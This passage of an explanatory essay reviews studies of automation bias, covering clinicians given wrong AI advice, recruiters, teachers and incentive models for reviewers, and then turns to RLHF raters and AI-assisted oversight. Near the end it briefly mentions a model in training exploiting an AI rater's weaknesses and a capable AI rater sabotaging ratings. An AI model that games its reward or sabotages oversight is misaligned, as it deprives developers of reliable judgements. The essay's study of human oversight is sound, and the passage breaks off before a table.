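In the group that classified first, participants' accuracy at detecting murmurs before seeing the recommendation didn't change significantly across the four blocks, even in the last one with its mismatched pictures. But their confidence in their first judgements was significantly lower by the third block, whereas trust in the system was significantly lower only by the fourth.

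Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question themselves when they disagreed with the system. This would be reasonable for a doctor who is right 75% of the time, believes that the system is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. The doctor should then expect the system alone to be right in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25) and to be right alone in 3% (0.04 × 0.75), so the system should be right in eight out of nine disagreements. If the system's real accuracy is 50%, the doctor is three times as likely as the system to be right when they disagree.

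A doctor who often disagrees with the system has reason to suspect a problem, but can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them is at fault. The doctor in this example would expect to disagree with the system on 27% of recordings. Once the system's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree on half. They would also disagree on half if the system were still excellent and the doctor had started to guess. Without feedback, a modest doctor could easily conclude that their own judgment had slipped. In the last block the disagreement would reach 75%, which a system with 96% accuracy could produce only if the doctor were doing much worse than guessing. Only a doctor who kept count could use this as a clue that the system had become unreliable.

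The claim that confidence fell "faster" than trust is uncertain. Across both groups, confidence in the final answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03. The fall in confidence became statistically detectable sooner, but participants rated their confidence ten times per block and their trust only twice, and their trust ratings varied much more from person to person. A fall in trust would therefore take longer to detect even if both had started together. The paper describes this finding as exploratory. It is safer to say that people lost confidence in a skill that hadn't declined, and that their trust in the system fell far less than its accuracy did.

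### Why deciding first was expected to help

People who see a recommendation first may start from it, look for signs that support it, and stop once they find some. For example, a doctor who has just read "abnormal" may hear a murmur in a normal heartbeat. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by having doctors make their own diagnosis before they see the system's.

There was good reason to expect this to work. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI. Designs that forced people to think, such as having them decide before seeing the advice, reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. They didn't eliminate it, and participants rated the most effective designs worst. The dermatology study described earlier also found more deference when the advice came first. According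 to Columbia DBMI, the researchers hadn't expected to see the effect so clearly in experienced clinicians.

With the heart sounds, cognitive forcing brought no overall improvement. In the last block, people who classified first finished with 52.1% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the recommendation first. The recommendations in that block contradicted every right first answer and agreed with every wrong one, so accuracy could fall below its unassisted level only if people gave up right answers. It did fall below that level, because cognitive forcing had people form their own opinion first but gave them no reason to prefer it to the system's.

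These results don't establish that cognitive forcing does harm. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. The data are consistent with a large harm or almost no effect in that block, but not with much benefit. Perhaps cognitive forcing helps people who would otherwise not think about the case, but does little for people who have thought about it and then lose confidence in their judgment. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

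The experiment has other limits, most of which Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the apparent effects of the failing system, though the steady unassisted accuracy makes this less likely. The abrupt collapse to 0% coincided with the mismatched pictures, so it isn't clear which drove the results in the last block. A real fault might come and go, or affect only some patients. Participants worked in a quiet room, on one small part of a diagnosis, without a patient to examine. A clinic adds other information, which could expose a wrong answer, but also time pressure and interruptions. More than a third of the participants were still students, although adjusting for experience didn't change the conclusions.

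### Other experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

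| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced group still rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares bad advice with good advice, not with radiologists working alone, so it overstates how much the bad advice reduced accuracy. Sánchez also points out that the error rate was far higher than in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

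AI can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Apparently they took the lack of a mark as a sign that the image was safe. The exact size of the drop means little because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had filled the test set with errors.

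Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. This suggests that at least some of what people call automation bias is a general readiness to take advice when unsure. The film-question experiments did not compare AI and human labels.

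#### Errors planted in a chatbot's answers

Training is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference material. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot.

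Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the doctor's reasoning on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps proposed. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only three of the second group's six cases contained errors, so the loss on those three must have been about twice as large if the errors didn't affect the other three.

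Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it compares good advice with mixed advice and can't show whether doctors given mixed advice would have done better with none.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint from the same line of research, found that physicians scored higher when the chatbot's advice came with additional cues. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the rating. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points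 higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The heart-sound participants also had a general accuracy figure, and it probably made them too trusting. They had no sign of which recommendations to doubt. The traffic light may have helped by providing one, though that trial tested the two cues only together. Its value in practice would depend on whether the rating models can spot the errors that chatbots make naturally. Other models may easily catch an error that a researcher inserts, but models trained on similar data could all make the same mistake and rate it green.

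#### How much agreement the system causes

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions every time but displayed them in only some of the consultations, which made it possible to estimate how often doctors who match a system's wrong diagnosis would have reached it anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't.

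So more than two thirds of the matching errors might have happened without the display. Over-reliance could explain the remaining 17 percentage points, but that difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant helped. The right diagnosis appeared among the physicians' top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. However, the physicians working without the assistant weren't allowed to look anything up, which favors the assistant in the comparison, and one of the paper's authors works for the company that makes it.

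How much doctors benefit from AI advice also depends on their expertise. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, first alone and then with a chatbot's list of ten possible diagnoses. Less experienced physicians improved significantly with the list, but specialists didn't. When the list omitted the correct disease, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse than before, even though they had already made their own diagnoses.

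Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why physicians with access to GPT-4 scored so much lower than the model alone. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

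Medical Economics reports on an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* which argues from such results that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also tends to do better than the two together. This is consistent with the earlier calculations about review. But much of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated examinations, where somebody has already decided which facts matter. It also comes from setups in which the doctor vets each answer, and there are other ways to divide the work.

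### Dividing the work differently

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and grouped the ways people and AI worked together into three broad kinds. The AI can act as an assistant or second reader, sort cases and decide which need more human attention, or propose an output for a person to verify. About 86% of the studies reported favourable results, on measures ranging from accuracy to user acceptance. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Nearly half therefore cannot show whether people using the AI did better than the AI alone.

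The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested the use of AI mainly to sort mammograms by risk, in more than 100,000 women. In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, according to the trial's first report (Lång et al., 2023). One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, on examinations scored 8 or higher, marks around suspicious areas.

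Sánchez sets out the final results.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds, so they include cancers that the readers missed. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI didn't increase them by more than a set margin. The lower figure in the AI group could be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, close to the 45% reduction expected if nine in ten examinations needed one reader instead of two.

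MASAI radiologists judged whether each woman's mammogram looked abnormal, even when the system scored her as low risk, whereas a doctor vetting suggestions, as in the heart-sound task, must judge whether the system is right, with its answer already on the screen or about to appear. The MASAI system was used mainly to select the mammograms for which a second reader would be most useful. If it gave a cancer too low a score, one radiologist still read the mammogram, but a second did not. The system's marks are also quick to check, because a radiologist can look at the marked spot, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis means redoing most of the reasoning.

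The scores and marks could still have influenced the radiologists, and the eye-tracking study is a reason to worry about cancers that AI leaves unmarked. In MASAI, any such harm was smaller than the benefit. The trial compared AI-supported readers with pairs of readers, so it shows that AI-supported reading matched or beat the human standard, but not that the radiologists did better than the AI would have alone. It also didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. It tested only one system in one national programme, and that system worked well throughout.

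When a deployed system works badly, the doctors using it may not find out. Hundreds of US hospitals installed a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez also summarises, found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A clinician sees alerts one patient at a time and doesn't see the cases in which the model gave no alert. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share oversight, since they can track a system's results over thousands of patients and spot a shift that no individual doctor would see.

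### When doctors stop using a system

The TRICORDER trial gave London general practices an AI stethoscope, which doctors could choose whether to use with their patients. The device records the heart's sound and electrical activity and checks for heart failure, valve disease, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors used it less as the trial went on. Practices with the stethoscope didn't diagnose significantly more heart failure overall than practices without it. Patients examined with it were more likely to receive a diagnosis, but this is weaker evidence because doctors chose whom to examine and may have picked patients they were already worried about.

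The decline in use may not reflect algorithm aversion. The clinicians cited workflow, such as the extra steps that the stethoscope added to a short appointment. A doctor can think a tool is accurate and still not use it for lack of time, which is the distinction between trust and reliance that Lee and See described. The clinicians' stated reasons don't prove that they trusted the stethoscope, but they make low use alone poor evidence of distrust.

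Evidence that a device is accurate might persuade doctors who doubt it but would not help doctors who lack the time to use it, so the distinction affects what a hospital should do next. Few studies could distinguish the two groups. Strong and colleagues found that only 57 of their 140 studies measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those did so by asking people about it.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

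A doctor who checks an AI system's work needs to be able to do the task without it. If regular use of AI weakens that ability, the doctor could catch a smaller share of the system's errors over the years, even while remaining just as careful.

The evidence so far comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks possible growths on the video helps doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the AI and 40.4% when they did not.

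Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed colonoscopies without AI before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other recorded factors.

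The study wasn't randomised, and critics have offered other explanations for the fall. Sánchez lists changes in the kinds of patients, seasonal variation and trends that were already under way. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even if AI caused the fall, three months of data can't show whether it lasts. The doctors might have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for a marker on the screen, in which case a short period of practice without AI might restore their detection rate.

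Trainees who rely on AI may never learn some diagnostic skills. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this "never-skilling", and distinguishes it from "deskilling", in which a doctor loses an ability they once had. Its example is a student who asks a chatbot for the possible causes of sudden breathlessness and so never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. The concern is plausible but largely unmeasured. The review supports it mainly with studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, a link that could also arise because weaker students rely on AI more.

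Hospitals could watch for a decline in doctors' skills by regularly testing them without AI, as Sánchez proposes, though nobody yet knows how often to test or how large a drop should cause alarm. Cognitive forcing may also help doctors keep their skills, an effect the heart-sound experiment didn't measure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making a diagnosis before seeing the system's could have this benefit even when it doesn't make the final diagnosis more accurate, though diagnosis would take longer.

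## Recruiters, graders and other reviewers of mostly correct output

Many organisations hire people to check AI output in bulk. Recruiters, for example, review applications that a system has already scored, and workers at data-labelling firms confirm labels that a model has proposed. Most of the output is right, and the employer can rarely see how carefully anyone checked it. Under these conditions, a more accurate system may get less careful review, which could cancel some or all of the gain in accuracy.

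### Recruiters with a better and a worse system

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants to interview. The job required mathematical ability, and the recruiters were told to judge applicants only on that. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that measured mathematical ability, so every decision had a right answer.

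He randomly assigned recruiters a system that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a perfect one, or none, and told them how accurate theirs was. They handled the first four applications alone and the next eight with the system, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The last 32 counted towards the results and came without feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click to open each part of an application, so he measured their effort by their clicks and the time they took.

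Recruiters with the 85% system put in less effort than those with the 75% system and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. Dell'Acqua reports that they also judged applicants less accurately. The difference in accuracy was small, according to figures that Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's regression results for the yes-or-no decision to interview.

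| | System alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 72.3% |
| Worse system | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better system | 85% | 74.4% |

The one-point gap between the two assisted groups is weak evidence that the better system did harm. The groups differed by a statistically significant amount only on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, and Collins notes that this difference barely passed the usual threshold. The table is stronger evidence that recruiters failed to benefit from the better system, since it was ten points more accurate but their decisions were not visibly better.

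Recruiters with the better system looked less carefully than the other group but still overrode many of the system's correct recommendations, although "Asleep at the wheel" suggests people who accept everything. They scored 74.4%, when accepting every recommendation would have scored 85%. They must have overridden between about 12% of the correct recommendations, if they caught none of the system's errors, and 30%, if they caught them all. Experienced recruiters did worse with the better system than inexperienced ones, which looks more like overconfidence than inattention. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

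It also isn't clear that accuracy caused the difference in effort. The instructions said the better system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that recruiters responded to this wording more than to the percentages. They can't have learned much from their own experience, because eight practice rounds would have included, on average, about one error from the better system and two from the worse one. If the wording was responsible, an employer could keep the better system and describe it more soberly.

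### Attention when errors are rare

People might review a better system's output less well because they miss its errors, or because they decide that looking for them isn't worth the effort.

Research on attention supports the first explanation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people operate a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, apparently because a steady system gave them less reason to keep looking. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, Naito (2026) expects that as errors in AI output become rarer, reviewers will check less and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain.

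Missing a larger share of errors when errors are rare can be partly reasonable. Suppose an oddity, such as a strange word choice, appears in 80% of a system's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. If one output in ten is wrong, an odd-looking output has a 47% chance of being wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is about 7%. A reviewer who overrode every odd-looking output would then spoil about 12 good ones for each error corrected.

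Reviewers also need time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid on average. The research wasn't about AI, but it suggests that review can become laxer even when the error rate stays the same. The volume of AI-written code puts programmers under similar time pressure.

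Neither the rarity of errors nor a lack of time explains the recruiters' behaviour very well. Errors on 15% of applications aren't rare, and both groups had an hour for the job.

### Why careful checking stops paying

The recruiters had less to gain from checking the better system. If the $20 bonus rose in proportion to accuracy over the 32 scored applications (Dell'Acqua doesn't give the formula), each right decision was worth about 63 cents. Checking an application perfectly would then have added an average of 9 cents to the bonus with the better system, compared with 16 cents with the worse one.

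Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the general problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their research, as a system's errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking for them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extended the argument to a much wider range of payment schemes.

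In their model, the system is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which has a personal cost c(e). More effort costs more, and each further bit costs at least as much as the last. When the system is wrong, the reviewer catches and corrects the error with probability q(e), which rises with effort and reaches 1 at full effort. The final output is right with probability

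1 − p(1 − q(e)).

This is the earlier formula for final accuracy with the false override rate set to zero, so reviewers in this model never override a correct output. The employer can't see e and can pay only for results.

In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct output. The reviewer's expected payoff is

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2.

A small increase in effort raises expected pay at the rate pR and the reviewer's cost at the rate e. The reviewer does best by increasing effort until these rates are equal, so e = pR, up to the maximum of 1. The employer has to pay R = 5 to hold effort at 0.5 when p = 0.10, and R = 50 when p = 0.01. The effort costs the reviewer 0.125 per output in both cases, but the employer's expected payment rises from 4.75 to 49.75. Since there are also fewer errors to find, the employer's cost per corrected error rises from 95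 to about 9,950.

An employer who leaves R at 5 gets less effort as the system improves.

| System's error rate (p) | Reviewer's effort (e) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% |

Halving the system's error rate from 20% to 10% makes the final output worse, because the reviewer goes from catching every error to catching half of them. Beyond that point, further improvements in the system outweigh the loss of effort. In Dell'Acqua's own model, decisions are similarly best when the system is either useless or perfect. Both models give some support to the idea that a worse system can lead to better decisions, but the result depends on the assumption that a reviewer who tries hard is always right. Recruiters working without AI were right 72% of the time. In a task like theirs, choosing a worse system to keep people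 alert would lose accuracy that their effort couldn't replace.

#### The two theorems

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem isn't peculiar to this example. Let W be the payment for a task, which can't be negative, and let e_min be the effort the employer wants to guarantee. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the reviewer cares only about average pay, then

E[W] ≥ C/p,

where E[W] is the expected payment and C is a positive constant that depends on e_min. In words, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

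Their second theorem covers any scheme that bases pay on which outputs turn out to be correct and never pays less for getting more right. It also allows for reviewers who dislike risk. In this case

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C log(1/p)),

where μ(w) is the value that the reviewer places on a payment w, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. The required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, although this minimum grows much more slowly. When p falls from 0.10 to 0.01, 1/p rises tenfold but log(1/p) only doubles.

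Random spot checks don't reduce the expected payment, because an employer who checks and pays for only one output in ten has to offer ten times the reward for each to produce the same effort. A bonus for a flawless batch can be much cheaper. In the simple case with p = 0.01, a bonus of about 82 for getting all of 100 outputs right also produces an effort of 0.5. The expected payment is about 50 for the whole batch, rather than about 50 for each output under the original scheme. But the employer has to find out whether all 100 outputs were right, and if p falls to 0.0001, producing the same effort with batches of 100 again costs about 50 per output. The theorems describe what happens as the error rate approaches zero, so they don't show that review is unaffordable at any particular error rate.

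If payments could be negative, an employer could pay a flat 0.4 per output and deduct 50 for each error that gets through. At p = 0.01 the reviewer would still choose an effort of 0.5, lose 0.25 per output in deductions on average, and come out slightly ahead after the cost of effort. But few employees would accept a fine equal to their pay for 125 outputs for one mistake, and many couldn't pay it. Someone who could lose a professional licence over a missed error faces a similar penalty.

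#### When reviewers stop checking altogether

In the simple case, effort declines smoothly because starting to check takes almost no work. Real checking often requires work up front, such as finding and opening the original file. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. They show that a small difference in ability to spot errors can make a worker switch abruptly between these options. The benefit of checking is proportional to the system's error rate, so if errors fall from 35% to 5%, a worker has to be seven times as good at detecting them for checking to be worthwhile. Workers below that level stop checking entirely, even if they judge the system accurately and have no bias in its favour.

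Employers can avoid some of this cost by directing effort to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Wharton's summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over systems that are equally reliable at everything. In the earlier example, 7% of the outputs the system flagged as doubtful were wrong, so R = 7 is enough to sustain an effort of 0.5 on those outputs. The remaining outputs, with one error in 300, would need R = 150 for the same effort, and the employer might do better to leave them unchecked.

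### Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors on purpose. With probability ρ, the system shows the reviewer an output that the employer has made wrong, which is called a sentinel item. The reviewer knows how common sentinel items are but not which ones they are, and earns a bonus b for each one corrected. The best effort then satisfies

ρμ(b)q′(e) = c′(e),

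where q′ and c′ are the rates at which the catch probability and the cost rise with effort. In the simple case, for a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, this becomes e = ρb.

Effort no longer depends on the system's natural error rate. If one output in 20 is a sentinel item and the bonus is 10, effort is 0.5 whether the system is wrong 10% or 0.01% of the time. The bonuses cost the employer 0.25 per output on average, far less than the 49.75 needed at p = 0.01 when pay depends on correct output. Sentinel items should also help with attention, since wrong outputs now make up about 6% of what the reviewer sees instead of 1%.

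The scheme makes it affordable to pay reviewers for effort, but the effort may still not be worth the money. Of 10,000 outputs, 500 would be sentinel items and 9,500 would be real, including 95 with errors. A reviewer with an effort of 0.5 would correct about 48 of those errors, but would introduce about 188 new ones if they also wrongly changed 2% of the correct outputs. The model leaves out such mistakes, and the bonus might increase them, because reviewers earn money for correcting sentinel items and lose nothing for changing a correct answer. To discourage this, an employer could also include outputs known to be correct and deduct part of the bonus when a reviewer changes one.

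Reviewers may also learn to recognise sentinel items. If planted errors look different from natural ones, a reviewer can collect the bonuses without checking anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways of making sentinel items. Employers can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may leave traces. They can also reuse real errors that reviewers corrected in the past, which are harder to recognise but limited in supply. This second method leaves out errors that every reviewer missed, so reviewers could have a high catch rate on old errors and a low one on the errors that most need catching.

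Planted errors can also remain in the output after review. In the example above, the reviewer misses half of the 500 sentinel items, leaving 250 planted errors along with about 47 real ones. A data-labelling firm can discard its sentinel items afterwards, but a hospital that planted a false diagnosis in a live patient's record would need a completely reliable way to remove it before anyone acted on it.

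Airport security avoids this problem by planting only images. The software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial, so no weapon boards the aircraft if the screener misses it. The method suits work in which the reviewer decides on one image at a time and the software can correct the record immediately. It is harder to apply where other people read or act on an output while it is still under review.

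There is still little evidence on how people who review AI output respond to payments of this kind. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on an opinion survey and a set of protein data. It cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on the survey and 70% on the protein data, but these savings assume that reviewers behave as the model predicts. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme involves monitoring workers and changing their pay, and ask employers to be open about this and pay fairly.

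### Whether professional duty fills the gap

One objection is that money isn't the only reason people check work. Nurses, accountants and teachers often care about getting things right, and many would be ashamed to approve something they hadn't read.

When reviewers care about more than pay, the effect on their effort depends on what they care about. Suppose a reviewer values each correct final output at v, on top of any pay. In the simple model, effort becomes p(R + v), so concern for results, like pay, motivates less checking as errors become rarer. A reviewer who wants good outcomes and knows that the system is right 99% of the time can reasonably feel that more checking would achieve little. If the reviewer instead values careful checking for its own sake, at d per unit of effort, effort becomes pR + d, and d does not shrink as the system improves. A pharmacist who reads every label because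 pharmacists are supposed to read labels will keep doing so even when the labels are nearly always right.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, allow for some motivation of this kind. In their model, workers put in a minimum of effort without extra pay, perhaps because the work interests them, and employers have to pay for anything beyond it. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, so the extra effort that careful work requires grows, and so does the pay needed to get it. Some firms respond by offering worse-paid jobs that require only passable work. Professional duty could prevent this only if it motivated workers to put in all the extra effort without extra pay, and employers who redesign jobs in this way may weaken that sense of duty.

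Wharton's summary claims that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no data. The recruiters are some evidence for it, since they were professionals with reputations to protect on the hiring platform, and their effort still varied with the system they used. But they were freelancers doing an hour's work for a stranger, and a teacher marking real pupils' work or a nurse checking a dose has stronger reasons to be careful.

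### When only the label changes

Reviewers can also treat the same error differently depending on who they think made it. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. The teachers were not paid for accuracy, but the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey.

Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with five answers, a list of which were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were right and the fair mark was 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. For the rest, one answer was right and the fair mark was 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told teachers at random that the proposed mark came from a colleague or an AI grader, and asked them for their own mark. The table shows how far teachers' marks were from the fair mark on average. A teacher who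 kept the 5 would be 3 points away.

| Proposed mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average gap under the "colleague" label. The raw averages differed by about 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no statistically significant difference. That estimate alone is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

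The experiment rules out several other explanations for poor review. Teachers saw only one exercise, so they had no time to grow complacent. The list of right and wrong answers let them work out the fair mark in seconds, and the label didn't change what they stood to gain by doing so. The result differs from the earlier finding that wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it came from "AI" or a "human expert".

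Much of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI, however. Teachers' marks were still well over a point from the fair mark under both labels, and teachers corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones. Some teachers may not have accepted that each right answer was worth two points. Goulas and colleagues found similar results when they moved the fair mark by a point either way, so such disagreement is less likely to explain the effect of the label.

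The reason the label mattered is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that an AI grader who marks harshly is competent. But they collected these opinions after the teachers had given their marks, so the teachers may have been justifying those marks. They also report that teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with teachers deferring to AI because they thought it more able. Younger teachers and those confident with technology seemed to defer more to harsh AI marks, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

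A school testing its reviewers would need to plant both harsh and lenient grading errors and measure the catch rate for each. A combined catch rate could look acceptable even if most of the missed errors lowered pupils' marks.

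## Raters who judge AI answers with help from AI

Developers of language models also hire reviewers to judge the models' answers. They use many of these judgements for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train assistants such as ChatGPT. A model writes several answers to a request, and people rate them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, then trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method is practical because judging an answer usually takes less time and skill than writing an ideal one.

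A recruiter who misses an error spoils one decision, but raters' errors can affect every answer the trained model later gives. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but shared ones don't. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model learns that preference and training strengthens it. Developers also use ratings to evaluate finished models, and a model will look better than it is if raters miss the same things it does.

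Raters sometimes miss serious faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". A second rater working alone gave such answers a much lower rating 6% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of answers. When it flagged a problem, raters who read the critique gave the answer a much lower rating 24% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of answers, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much the critiques helped.

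CriticGPT is an early version of scalable or amplified oversight, a proposal to give raters AI help so that they can judge work too long or difficult to check alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons not to hand all the rating to AI, though that would be simpler. A model in training could learn to exploit an AI rater's particular weaknesses, a capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings, and people are the authority on what people want. These reasons assume that a person with AI help can still notice what the AI gets wrong.

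### Raters and models make different mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested that assumption with 416 online crowd workers, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Depending on the item, workers judged whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. For each item, the researchers collected three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of help. They treated each set of three as a committee and took the most common answer as its decision.

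Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. The table shows how often they were right on the same items. The values in the left column and in the cell where both were wrong come directly from the published figures or were calculated from them by subtraction.

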